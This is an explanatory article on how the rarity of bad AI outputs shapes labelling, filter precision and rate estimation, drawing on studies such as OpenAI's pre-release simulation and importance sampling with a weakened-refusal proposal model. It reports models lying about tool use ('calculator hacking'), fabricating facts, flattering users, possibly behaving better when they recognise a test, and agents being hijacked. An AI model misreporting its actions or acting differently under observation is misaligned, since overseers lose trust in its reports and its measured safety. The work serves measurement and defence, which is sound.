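# How the base rate of bad outputs should shape feedback collection and filter design

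## What a base rate is and why it governs labelling

The base rate of a harm, also called its prevalence, is the share of an AI system's outputs that are bad in some defined way. It matters because developers improve AI assistants with feedback. People or other language models read some of the outputs and record which ones are acceptable, and developers can use those records to train the assistant or a separate program that monitors it. The lower the base rate, the fewer bad outputs the readers are likely to find in a given number of outputs, and some of the most serious harms are very rare.

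Suppose an assistant gives 10 million answers a day, and its developer has a label budget of 10,000, the number of answers it can pay trusted judges to examine. If a harm occurs in 5% of answers, as invented citations might, the assistant produces 500,000 bad answers a day. At a rate of 0.1%, it produces 10,000. At 1 in 100,000, which might be the rate for workable poison instructions, it produces 100. As in medical testing, an answer that is truly bad by the chosen definition is called a positive, and an acceptable one is called a negative. A grader is a language model that labels answers in place of a person.

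### A share of what, and among whom

A base rate depends on the unit being counted. Suppose each conversation with the assistant has 20 answers, and each answer is bad with probability 0.1%, independently of the others. Then the share of conversations with at least one bad answer is 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2%, which is roughly twenty times the rate per answer. The gap is smaller when conversations are shorter or when bad answers are concentrated in a few conversations. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), which deals with users' abuse of assistants, at least one detector fired on 4.96% of user turns and 6.82% of conversations.

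The rate also depends on whether one counts users or messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) found possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.07% of the users active in a given week, but in 0.01% of messages. Both figures describe what users bring to ChatGPT, not how often it answers badly. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) tries to estimate a number of conversations from a share of users, and points out that this is error-prone because one user may have several such conversations and a conversation that runs past the end of a week may count twice.

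A base rate can also be measured per prompt, though this is less obvious because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore gave each prompt its own probability of producing the bad behaviour, then asked what fraction of prompts exceed a chosen probability. Suppose one prompt in a thousand produces a bad answer every time and the rest never do, or that every prompt produces a bad answer one time in a thousand. The rate per answer is 0.1% in both cases. But if a prompt counts as dangerous when it fails at least half the time, the rate per prompt is 0.1% in the first case and zero in the second.

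The choice of population can change the base rate more than the choice of unit. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude for moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They found such potential in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and in under 1% of those on software development. Selecting for difficult cases raises the rate further. OpenAI's automated graders scored an earlier version of GPT-5 as compliant in only 27% of more than 1,000 challenging mental-health conversations, a failure rate of 73%. OpenAI had picked those cases because they were likely to go wrong, and cautioned that such error rates do not represent average traffic. If signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages, a model that got every reply to them wrong would still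 fail in this way in only about 1 in 10,000 answers overall. Hostile users are another distinct population, because they search for prompts that produce bad outputs.

The developer should usually use a base rate whose unit matches what the filter will act on, measured in the traffic where it will act. If the filter blocks single answers, the developer needs a rate per answer. But some risks only become visible over several messages, as OpenAI has found with users in distress, and for those the judges may have to read and label whole conversations. For the example assistant, the unit is the answer and the population is ordinary use. Unselected outputs from the current model under ordinary use are its own samples, which researchers also call on-policy samples.

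### What 10,000 random labels find

If judges label n of the model's own samples and the base rate is p, they find np positives on average. With 10,000 labels, they find an average of 500 positives if the base rate is 5%, 10 if it is 0.1%, and 0.1 if it is 0.001%.

A tenth of a positive is an average over many possible samples, and most samples with that average contain no positives at all. Each labelled answer has probability 1 − p of being harmless, and the answers are independent, so all n are harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. When p is small, this is close to e^(−np). At a base rate of 0.1%, the chance of finding no positives is about 1 in 22,000. At 1 in 100,000, it is about 90%, so the developer would most likely use the entire labelling budget without finding one example of the harm. To expect 500 positives at that rate, the judges would have to label 50 million answers, which is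 everything the assistant produces in five days.

Even the ten positives at a 0.1% base rate are less useful for training a classifier than they seem, because one harm usually covers several failure modes (distinct ways of being bad), and examples of one do not train the classifier to recognise another. Ten bad answers spread evenly over five failure modes provide only two examples of each.

A sample with no bad answers is also poor evidence of safety. On the day the judges found nothing, users still received about 100 bad answers. Jones and colleagues describe the same mismatch across the industry, where evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries while deployed models process billions a day. They give the chance of at least one bad output as one minus the product of (1 − p_i) over all queries, where p_i is the probability that query i produces a bad output. If all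 n queries have the same probability p, this becomes 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is one minus the chance that a sample of n contains no bad outputs.

### What a flag is worth

A filter is a classifier that scores each output, plus a rule for what happens when the score exceeds a threshold, such as blocking the output or sending it to a person. At a given threshold, the filter's recall, r, is the share of bad outputs it flags (the false negative rate is 1 − r), and its false positive rate, f, is the share of acceptable outputs it flags. People who handle the flags will care more about precision, the share of flagged outputs that are bad.

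Bayes' rule connects these quantities. A fraction p of all outputs is bad and the filter flags a fraction r of those, so correct flags make up rp of all traffic. False flags make up f(1 − p). Precision is the correct flags divided by all the flags:

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Now give the example assistant a filter with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, which sounds respectable.

| Base rate | Bad answers flagged per day | Acceptable answers flagged per day | Precision |
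|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 450,000 | 95,000 | 83% |
| 0.1% | 9,000 | 99,900 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90 | 99,999 | 0.09% |

The filter is the same in every row. It raises close to 100,000 false alarms a day in each case because nearly all the answers are acceptable. Only the number of real alarms changes.

The rule is easier to use with odds. The odds that a flag is right equal the odds that an output was bad to begin with, p/(1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio, r/f, which is 90 for the example filter. For half of the flags to be right, the likelihood ratio has to reach (1 − p)/p. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent crime, gives this as 99 for a base rate of 1%. For the assistant's three base rates, the required ratios are 19, 999 and 99,999. With recall at 90%, reaching the largest of these requires a false positive rate of at most about 9 in a million.

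Better recall would barely raise precision. At the lowest base rate, a filter that caught every bad answer would have a precision of 0.10% instead of 0.09%. Almost all the possible improvement would come from lowering the false positive rate. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about software that detects break-ins on computer networks. In its example, a site has a million log records a day and two intrusions, each touching ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. A detector that flagged every intrusion record would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. The base-rate fallacy is the human habit of ignoring the base rate. If a disease affects 1 person in 10,000 and a test is right 99% of the time for sick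 and healthy people alike, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

Some tests of filters still ignore the base rate. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of software meant to detect when an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. In the test sets that mixed good and bad cases, 16% to 86% of the cases were attacks or anomalies. One detector they built caught 77% of attacks and wrongly flagged 19% of harmless sessions. On a test set split evenly between attacks and harmless sessions, those figures imply a precision of 80%. At an attack rate of 2%, precision falls to 7.6%, and at 0.1% it falls to 0.4%. A simple remedy is to report precision at several assumed base rates next to the figures from a balanced test set, as *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety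 filter, does for base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%.

The formula assumes that r and f stay constant as p varies, but f can change because it depends on which acceptable outputs the filter processes. Abbasi and colleagues found that their detector flagged 12% of plainly benign sessions and 39% of hard negatives, which are acceptable cases that a classifier tends to mistake for bad ones. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision was 11.7% when the negatives were all benign sessions and 3.9% when they were all hard negatives. Any report of precision should therefore describe the negatives as well as give the base rate.

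### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is close to useless for judging a classifier when nearly everything is acceptable. A filter that never flags anything is right about every acceptable answer, so its accuracy is 1 − p, which is 95%, 99.9% and 99.999% at base rates of 5%, 0.1% and 0.001%. The filter with 90% recall does better at a base rate of 5%, with an accuracy of 98.55%. At 0.1% its accuracy is 98.99%, almost a full point worse than never flagging anything, even though it would catch 9,000 bad answers a day.

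A filter is more accurate than no filter only when its precision is above 50%, meaning that more than half of its flags are correct. So a developer who picks filters by accuracy will reject any filter whose flags are mostly wrong, however much harm it would have stopped. That might be the right decision if a false alarm is as bad as a missed harm. Accuracy counts the two errors equally, which hardly anyone would accept when the harm is serious.

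*The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes how Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published 2,803 forecasts in 1884 of whether a tornado would strike a district, of which 96.6% were correct. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert replied that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2% of the time, because a tornado occurred on only 51 of the 2,803 occasions. Finley had predicted 28 of the 51, with 72 false alarms, and people in the path of those 28 might have preferred his forecasts to the more accurate rule. Gilbert proposed leaving the easy cases out of the score and dividing the 28 hits by the number of occasions on which a tornado was either forecast or seen, which gives 23%. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, later applied base rates to psychologists' diagnostic tests.

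The more accurate of two working filters can also be the wrong choice. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) compared safety classifiers that reason in writing before giving a verdict with the same classifiers answering directly. Reasoning improved overall accuracy, but at a fixed false positive rate of 1%, it reduced one classifier's recall from 40.0% to 13.8%.

### Two uses for the same labels

A developer can use labels to train the model to stop producing bad outputs, or to build a filter around it. Many do both. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) judged that current methods of training a model to refuse harmful requests are not robust enough alone, so they built a separate classifier to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Filters in production have to flag a much smaller share of traffic than the one in the example. In *Constitutional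 Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that the system they built around Claude flagged 0.05% of production traffic. At that rate, the example assistant's filter would raise 5,000 flags a day instead of 100,000 or more.

The two uses interfere with each other because training the model lowers the base rate, which makes each of the filter's flags less likely to be correct even though the filter is unchanged. OpenAI estimated that one update cut undesired responses in difficult mental-health conversations by 65%. A cut of that size would lower the example assistant's rate of bad answers from 5% to 1.75% and its filter's precision from 83% to 62%. Users would be better off, but the people reviewing flags would see more false alarms for each real one.

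The developer should therefore work in order, measuring the base rate before spending most of the label budget. The base rate determines whether 10,000 random labels will yield 500 positives or, most likely, none. The developer next collects data from the model's own samples if they contain enough positives, and otherwise uses enriched data, which is selected or produced to contain a higher proportion of bad outputs than occurs in use. The developer then trains the filter, often on a mixture very different from ordinary traffic, sets its threshold for the base rate in use, and tests it on outputs that weren't used to build it. If the labels have also been used to train the model, the base rate has changed and the developer needs to measure it again.

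## Measuring how often bad outputs occur

The simplest way to measure a base rate is to sample answers uniformly at random from the traffic the filter will act on and have the judges label them. If they find k bad answers among n, the estimate is k/n. This estimate can be badly off when k is small, so the developer should report an interval with it.

### Intervals for small counts

By the rule of three, if the judges label n answers and find no bad ones, the base rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The rule holds because the chance of finding none at a base rate of p is about e^(−np), which is below 5% when p is above 3/n. With 10,000 labels the limit is 0.03%, so the example assistant could still be giving up to about 3,000 bad answers a day. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 labels with no positives. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*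 (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to 100,000 graded conversations, where a harm with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

If the judges find k positives, the developer can use an exact binomial interval. Its upper end is the rate at which the chance of finding k or fewer positives is 2.5%, and its lower end is the rate at which the chance of finding k or more is 2.5%.

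| Positives in 10,000 labels | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 0.037% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0003% to 0.056% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.048% to 0.18% |
| 500 | 5% | 4.6% to 5.4% |

The limit in the top row is 0.037% instead of 0.03% because this interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the rule of three puts the whole 5% at the upper end. The textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails in the first two rows because its width is zero when there are no positives and its lower end is negative when there is one.

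Precision depends mostly on the number of positives, k. The standard error is about 1/√k of the estimate, so it is about 32% of the estimate with 10 positives and 10% with 100.

These intervals account only for chance variation in which answers were sampled. They're too narrow if many of the sampled answers come from the same few conversations, and they don't account for labeling errors.

### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

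The example developer can't pay people to label 300,000 answers, but a grader could do it cheaply. Like a filter, though, a grader can raise more false flags than true ones when a harm is rare. With recall r and false positive rate f, it flags a share q = rp + f(1 − p) of all answers. Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists use to turn the share of people who test positive for a disease into the share who have it:

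p = (q − f) / (r − f)

Suppose the true rate of bad outputs is 0.05%, and the grader has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.5%. It correctly flags 0.045% of all answers and wrongly flags 0.4998%, so the measured rate is 0.545%, about eleven times the true one. Putting the measured rate into the formula gives (0.545% − 0.5%) / (0.9 − 0.005), which is the true rate of 0.05%.

This works only if the developer knows f very precisely. A developer who believed that f was 0.4% would get a corrected rate of 0.16%, about three times the true rate. One who believed it was 0.6% would get an impossible rate of −0.06%. If the judges used their whole budget on 10,000 acceptable answers to see how many the grader flags, the standard error of f would be 0.07 percentage points, which is more than the base rate itself. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the base rate would take about 2 million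 labels.

Having the judges check only the answers the grader flags takes much less labeling. If the grader reads a million answers, it flags about 5,450, of which 450 are truly bad. The judges label a random 1,000 of the flagged answers and find about 83 bad ones. Multiplying 8.3% by the flagged share of 0.545% gives 0.045%, the rate of bad answers that the grader catches, with an interval of roughly a fifth either way. This calculation doesn't require f. Dividing by the grader's recall gives the full base rate, but a grader's recall, like a filter's, is hard to measure when bad answers are rare. Without a recall figure, 0.045% is an estimated lower bound on the base rate.

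### Forecasting the rate before release

Randomly sampling a model's traffic works only after release, because an unreleased model has no traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested a way to forecast the rates of bad outputs before release at OpenAI. They sample user messages uniformly from conversations with an earlier model, cut each conversation off after the sampled message, and have the unreleased model write the next answer. Graders built on GPT-5 Thinking check these answers, and the share they flag in each category is the forecast. After release, the same graders check the new model's real traffic, so the team can compare the forecast and observed rates.

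The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series deployments between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from disallowed sexual content to lying about the use of tools. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its final forecasts before looking at the production results, though after the model's release, because it had improved the simulation in the meantime. Some of the results, per 100,000 answers, were:

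| Category | Previous model's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Realised rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the same work, reports that the median forecast is off by a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. The method predicted large changes well. Among disallowed-content rates that moved by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, against 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts. Overall, though, it did only about as well as assuming that GPT-5.4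 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It is therefore mainly useful for predicting large changes, which are also what a developer most needs to know about before a release.

The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the realised rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own production traffic again. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the production rates. The actual simulation didn't, and the mismatch accounted for most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been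 about 2.5-fold. The team suspects that the main cause of the mismatch was a difference, since fixed, between the software that generated the simulated answers and the software that serves users. Tool use remains harder to simulate, because a search or a file edit depends on things outside the conversation that may have changed.

The same graders produce both the forecast and realised rates, so any steady rate of false positives would appear in both, and the two could agree closely while both were far from the truth. The low measured rates limit how large this error can be. A grader that flagged only 3.7 answers in 100,000 for self-harm can't have had a false positive rate much above that. But most of those flags could still be false, and only checking them would show how many are.

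Real conversations have another advantage over written tests, which models often recognise. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, but about 99% or more of the examples in traditional evaluations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the measured rate of bad outputs will be too low. Outsiders can get some of the same benefit from public data. The Sheahan and Carroll study used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and 95% of its forecasts were within about a factor of 11 of the production rate. Errors were much larger for misbehaviour involving tools and long tasks, which are scarce in WildChat.

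The simulation cannot reliably detect very rare behaviours. For new kinds of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect anything that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. Allowing for up to ten new kinds and a 5% chance of missing any of them, they calculated a threshold of 0.00286%, or about 20 expected appearances. On the example assistant, a harm just below that threshold could occur 280 times a day without the audit detecting it. For known behaviours, OpenAI puts the limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages.

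A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest that later versions of the method could sample more heavily where misbehaviour is likely and then correct for the uneven sampling. They add that this would still fail if a new model had abilities that never came up in old conversations. OpenAI still considers adversarial testing necessary for such risks.

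### Sampling more where bad answers are likely

The standard way to measure how often bad outputs occur is stratified sampling. The developer divides traffic into groups, or strata, samples each at its own rate, and averages the share of bad outputs found in each, weighting each stratum by its share of traffic.

Suppose a simple keyword screen marks 1% of the example assistant's answers as suspicious. The true base rate is 0.1%, or 10,000 bad answers a day, and 8,000 of them are in the suspicious 1%. The rate is therefore 8% among the suspicious answers and about 0.02% among the rest. If the judges label 5,000 answers from each group, they find about 400 bad answers in the first group and one in the second. The estimate is 0.01 × 8% + 0.99 × 0.02%, or about 0.1%. Its standard error is 0.020 percentage points, compared with 0.032 for a simple random sample of 10,000.

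Nearly all of that remaining error comes from the second stratum, where each bad answer found represents about 2,000 in the traffic. The best split for measuring the rate therefore puts about 1,600 labels in the suspicious stratum and 8,400 in the rest, which lowers the standard error to 0.017 points. A developer collecting positives for training would want nearly the opposite split, since those 8,400 labels would turn up only one or two bad answers.

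Stratification helps much less when only 1 in 100,000 answers is bad. Suppose a grader reads all 10 million answers and flags 90 of the 100 bad ones along with 5,000 acceptable ones. The judges label all 5,090 flagged answers and find the 90. They spend the remaining 4,910 labels on unflagged answers and, almost certainly, find no bad ones. By the rule of three, the rate among unflagged answers is below 0.061%, so up to about 6,100 of them could be bad. The developer therefore knows there were at least 90 bad answers that day and, with 95% confidence, no more than about 6,200. To narrow that range, the developer needs either far more labels or evidence about what the grader misses.

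### Importance sampling

Stratified sampling selects from answers that the model has already given. Importance sampling generates new ones. The developer takes a second model, called the proposal, that misbehaves more often than the model under study (the target), draws answers from the proposal, and corrects for the difference by weighting each one:

estimated rate = (1/n) × Σ bad(x) × P_target(x) / P_proposal(x)

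The sum runs over the n sampled answers. Bad(x) is 1 if the judge labels answer x bad and 0 otherwise. The weight is the probability that the target gives x divided by the probability that the proposal gives it. For example, an answer that is a thousand times more likely under the proposal than under the target has a weight of 1/1000.

Take a single prompt with only three possible answers, a refusal and two bad answers, A and B.

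| Answer | Probability under target | Probability under proposal | Weight | Expected count in 500 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.99% | 80% | 1.25 | 400 |
| Bad answer A | 0.002% | 10% | 0.0002 | 50 |
| Bad answer B | 0.008% | 10% | 0.0008 | 50 |

The weights of the bad answers add up to 50 × 0.0002 + 50 × 0.0008 = 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.01%, the target's true rate of bad answers. The standard error is about 11% of the estimate. Direct sampling would need about 860,000 answers to match that precision. A sample of 500 answers drawn directly from the target would contain no bad answers 95% of the time.

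The example also shows how the method can go wrong. If the proposal never produced answer B, the estimate would settle at 0.002%, a fifth of the true rate, and taking more samples would not reveal the error. If the proposal produced B once in a thousand answers, most runs of 500 would contain no B, and in the rest the estimate would jump upwards. Mistakes by the judge distort the estimate even more. A refusal has a weight of 1.25, so a single refusal wrongly labelled bad would add 1.25/500, or 0.25%, to the estimate, which is 25 times the true rate.

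In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to five open-weight models trained to refuse harmful requests. They first showed that one answer per prompt is weak evidence of how these models behave. They gave 313 plainly harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, without tricks to get around its safety training. When the model answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it generated 10,000 random answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

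The researchers built a proposal by weakening each model's tendency to refuse. They compared the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts, took the average difference as a "refusal direction", and partly removed that direction while the model was writing. Removing too much makes harmful answers common but unlike anything the original model would write, so the importance weights become erratic. They kept the proposal close to the original model in two ways: mixing the two models' probabilities for each word, and letting the altered model write only the first words before the original took over. They chose the settings on a tenth of the requests.

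With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples. Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and say that 500 are enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. They also measured how often answers to harmless but leading questions contained flattery or invented facts, and found the largest reduction in samples when the behaviour was rarest. These reductions are useful but far smaller than in the three-answer example, because real answers are hundreds of words long and small differences at each word multiply into large differences in weight.

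The estimates have also been checked only down to rates of about 1 in 10,000, because 10,000 direct samples can't check anything much rarer and the comparison left out requests for which direct sampling found nothing. Some published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, and no comparable check confirms them. To use the method, a developer needs the model's weights to build the altered version, the probabilities that both versions give to each answer, a judge that very rarely mislabels acceptable answers, and a proposal that can produce every kind of failure that matters.

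### One prompt is not all traffic

Even a perfect estimate of this kind applies to only one prompt. The base rate for traffic is an average over all prompts, weighted by how often users send each one. If a prompt produces a bad answer one time in 10,000 and makes up a millionth of traffic, it contributes one bad answer per 10 billion responses.

Similar prompts can have very different rates of harmful answers, so testing only one wording of a request can miss the risk. Angell and colleagues used Grok-3 to reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more likely to elicit harmful answers. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's probability was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording.

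The choice of prompts matters as much when the estimate covers a whole population of prompts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) measured how often models write extremely long or repetitive answers to random strings of words from a helper model's vocabulary. They used splitting, which breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, they sent 1,000 prompts and kept the tenth with the longest answers, all above 878 tokens (word fragments). They generated variations on those prompts, again kept the tenth with the longest answers, and repeated the step once more. About a third of the answers in the final group passed 20,000 tokens, so they estimated the rate of such answers as 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 0.03%. This took 3,700 queries. Direct sampling with the same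 number would have found about one such answer.

Splitting needs only the model's answers, so outsiders can use it on commercial models. But it needs a measure that rises gradually as an answer approaches the bad outcome. Length works for this, while a yes-or-no label for poison instructions doesn't show whether an answer is getting closer to giving them. The result also depends on the prompts. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 passed 20,000 tokens on 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary and 0.93% of those built from another model's. Eshra and colleagues say such figures are for comparing models under fixed conditions and aren't estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use.

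Jones and colleagues try to forecast the highest failure probability among the many prompts that users will send, based on a much smaller set of test prompts. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. They first convert each test prompt's failure probability P to a score, −log(−log P). Among the highest-scoring prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score should fall roughly linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to higher scores.

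In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent of the worst probability by a constant factor. Suppose that, among 1,000 test prompts, the probability of a bad output is 10^−6 at the top 1% and 10^−4 at the top 0.1%. The exponent shrinks from −6 to −4, a factor of two-thirds. Another tenfold increase takes it to −2.67, and one more to −1.78. The worst of 100,000 prompts is therefore forecast to fail with probability 10^−1.78, or about one time in 60, even though no test prompt failed more than about one time in 10,000.

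To test this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, they forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts from samples of 100 to 1,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance. Still, the line is fitted to only ten prompts, so an unlucky sample can shift it a long way. In most of these tests, they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little compute but can differ from the probability of any harmful answer. Angell and colleagues offer their method to supply the missing figure.

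The forecast also assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same population. If the test set consists of requests for dangerous chemistry, the result applies only to such requests. To turn it into a base rate for the assistant, the developer would also need to know what share of the assistant's traffic those requests make up.

### How far the estimators agree

When a probability is high enough to estimate by direct sampling, the newer methods mostly agree with that estimate. Eshra and colleagues compared splitting with direct sampling in four settings, and in each the average of five splitting runs fell inside the direct-sampling interval. They claim accuracy only for the range those checks cover.

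At lower probabilities, the methods disagree. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, defines the general problem as estimating the probability that a model's output has some property when that probability is too small for ordinary sampling to detect. The researchers tested methods on very small language models, estimating how often a particular word fragment would be the model's top choice on random input. They knew the true probabilities, between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, from billions of samples, but each method could run the model only about 65,000 times. Importance sampling over inputs did best, beating methods that fit a distribution to the model's internal activity and extend it into the tail.

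But many of the estimates were exactly zero, which incurs an infinite penalty under the scoring formula. To avoid this, the researchers adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which are unknown in practice. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) ran the same benchmark with a score that stays finite at zero, so no adjustment was needed. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest targets because it never found an input that triggered them. The best extrapolation method, which treats two parts of the model's internal activity as independent, avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu's own method, which applies splitting to the internal activity, gave estimates that were closer to the truth on average but varied more.

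Splitting did as well as or better than the extrapolation method when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but extrapolation did better when underestimates counted much more, because it tended to overestimate. A developer checking for a catastrophic harm might therefore reasonably prefer extrapolation, while one deciding how many reviewers to hire might not.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, show how uncertain a single method's estimates can be even under easy conditions. They studied one prompt on a tiny model that writes children's stories and estimated how often its text would be very hard to read. Their method reached probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling did with about the same amount of generated text. But for the rarest outputs, estimates based on half of each sampling run sometimes differed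 from those based on the full run by nearly as much as the estimate itself, so they describe these results as likely to be of the right order of magnitude. If the example developer got a rate of 1 in 100,000 from such a method, it would be safer to plan for 10 to 1,000 bad answers a day than for exactly 100.

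## When bad outputs are common: labelling the model's own outputs in rounds

At a base rate of 5%, 10,000 random labels contain about 500 bad outputs, which is enough to start training on. The developer has the judges label a random sample of the current model's answers and perhaps rewrite the bad ones. It then adds the results to the data from earlier rounds and retrains. The new model makes different mistakes, so the developer repeats the cycle with a fresh sample of the new model's answers.

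The reason for taking a fresh sample each time comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert.

### Why copying an expert once can fail

Suppose a program learns to steer from recordings of a good driver. Good drivers stay in the middle of the road, so the recordings show little else. When the program drifts towards the edge, it has few examples to copy and will probably drift further.

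Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how fast such errors can accumulate. Suppose a task has T steps, and at each step the program disagrees with the expert with probability ε in situations the expert would meet. In the worst case, the program gets every step wrong after its first mistake, so a first mistake at step t leads to T − t + 1 mistakes in total. Adding up ε(T − t + 1) over all steps gives about εT²/2 expected mistakes, and the formal bound on how much worse the program can do than the expert is T²ε. In a task of 100 steps with ε = 0.1%, the program would average about 5 mistakes per run with the worst compounding, compared with 0.1 if mistakes didn't compound.

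Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. In the first round, the learner copies the expert as before. In each later round, the learner acts, and the expert says what it would have done in every situation the learner reached. The learner then retrains on these corrections together with the data from all earlier rounds. At the end, the developer keeps the version that does best in validation. The expert can also choose some of the actions in early rounds, so that a poor first learner doesn't fill the data with situations that a better one would never reach.

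With DAgger, ε is the error rate in situations the learner gets into, so it already includes errors that follow from earlier mistakes. Let u be the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is then at most uTε, which grows linearly with the task length T. If u is 3 and the error rate is again 0.1%, the bound for 100 steps is 0.3.

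Ross and colleagues tested this in a racing game, Super Tux Kart, on a track that the kart can fall off. Each round added one lap of data. When the program trained only on a human's laps, more laps brought no improvement, because they were too similar and didn't show how to recover from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where accuracy on single characters rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. A wrong guess there changes only a small part of what the program sees next, so errors compound less.

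### What the linear bound assumes

The bound is useful only if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. If one wrong step ruins the rest of the task, as when an AI agent deletes the only copy of a file, u is about as large as T and the growth is quadratic in T again.

The expert must also be able to respond in any situation the learner reaches. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) describes how difficult this is in robotics, where people struggle to give good corrections while control keeps switching between them and the machine. Judging finished answers is easier, but DAgger needs the right action, which a label of "bad" doesn't supply. A rewritten answer does supply it, but takes more work to produce.

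Some version of the learner must be able to do well on all the situations collected. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) points out that if the learner cannot represent the expert's behaviour, neither a better algorithm nor more computation will remove the resulting error. The training method must also be "no-regret", meaning that its average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. Methods with this property exist for strongly convex losses, but neural networks don't have such losses, so the bound can guide work on language models but isn't guaranteed to hold for them.

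Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that copying an expert once can also give linear rather than quadratic growth. The proof assumes that the learner trains with log loss (it maximises the probability of the expert's actions) and can represent the expert exactly. It also assumes that the expert is deterministic and follows the same policy at every step. Under those conditions, no method that collects data on the learner's own states can do better in general.

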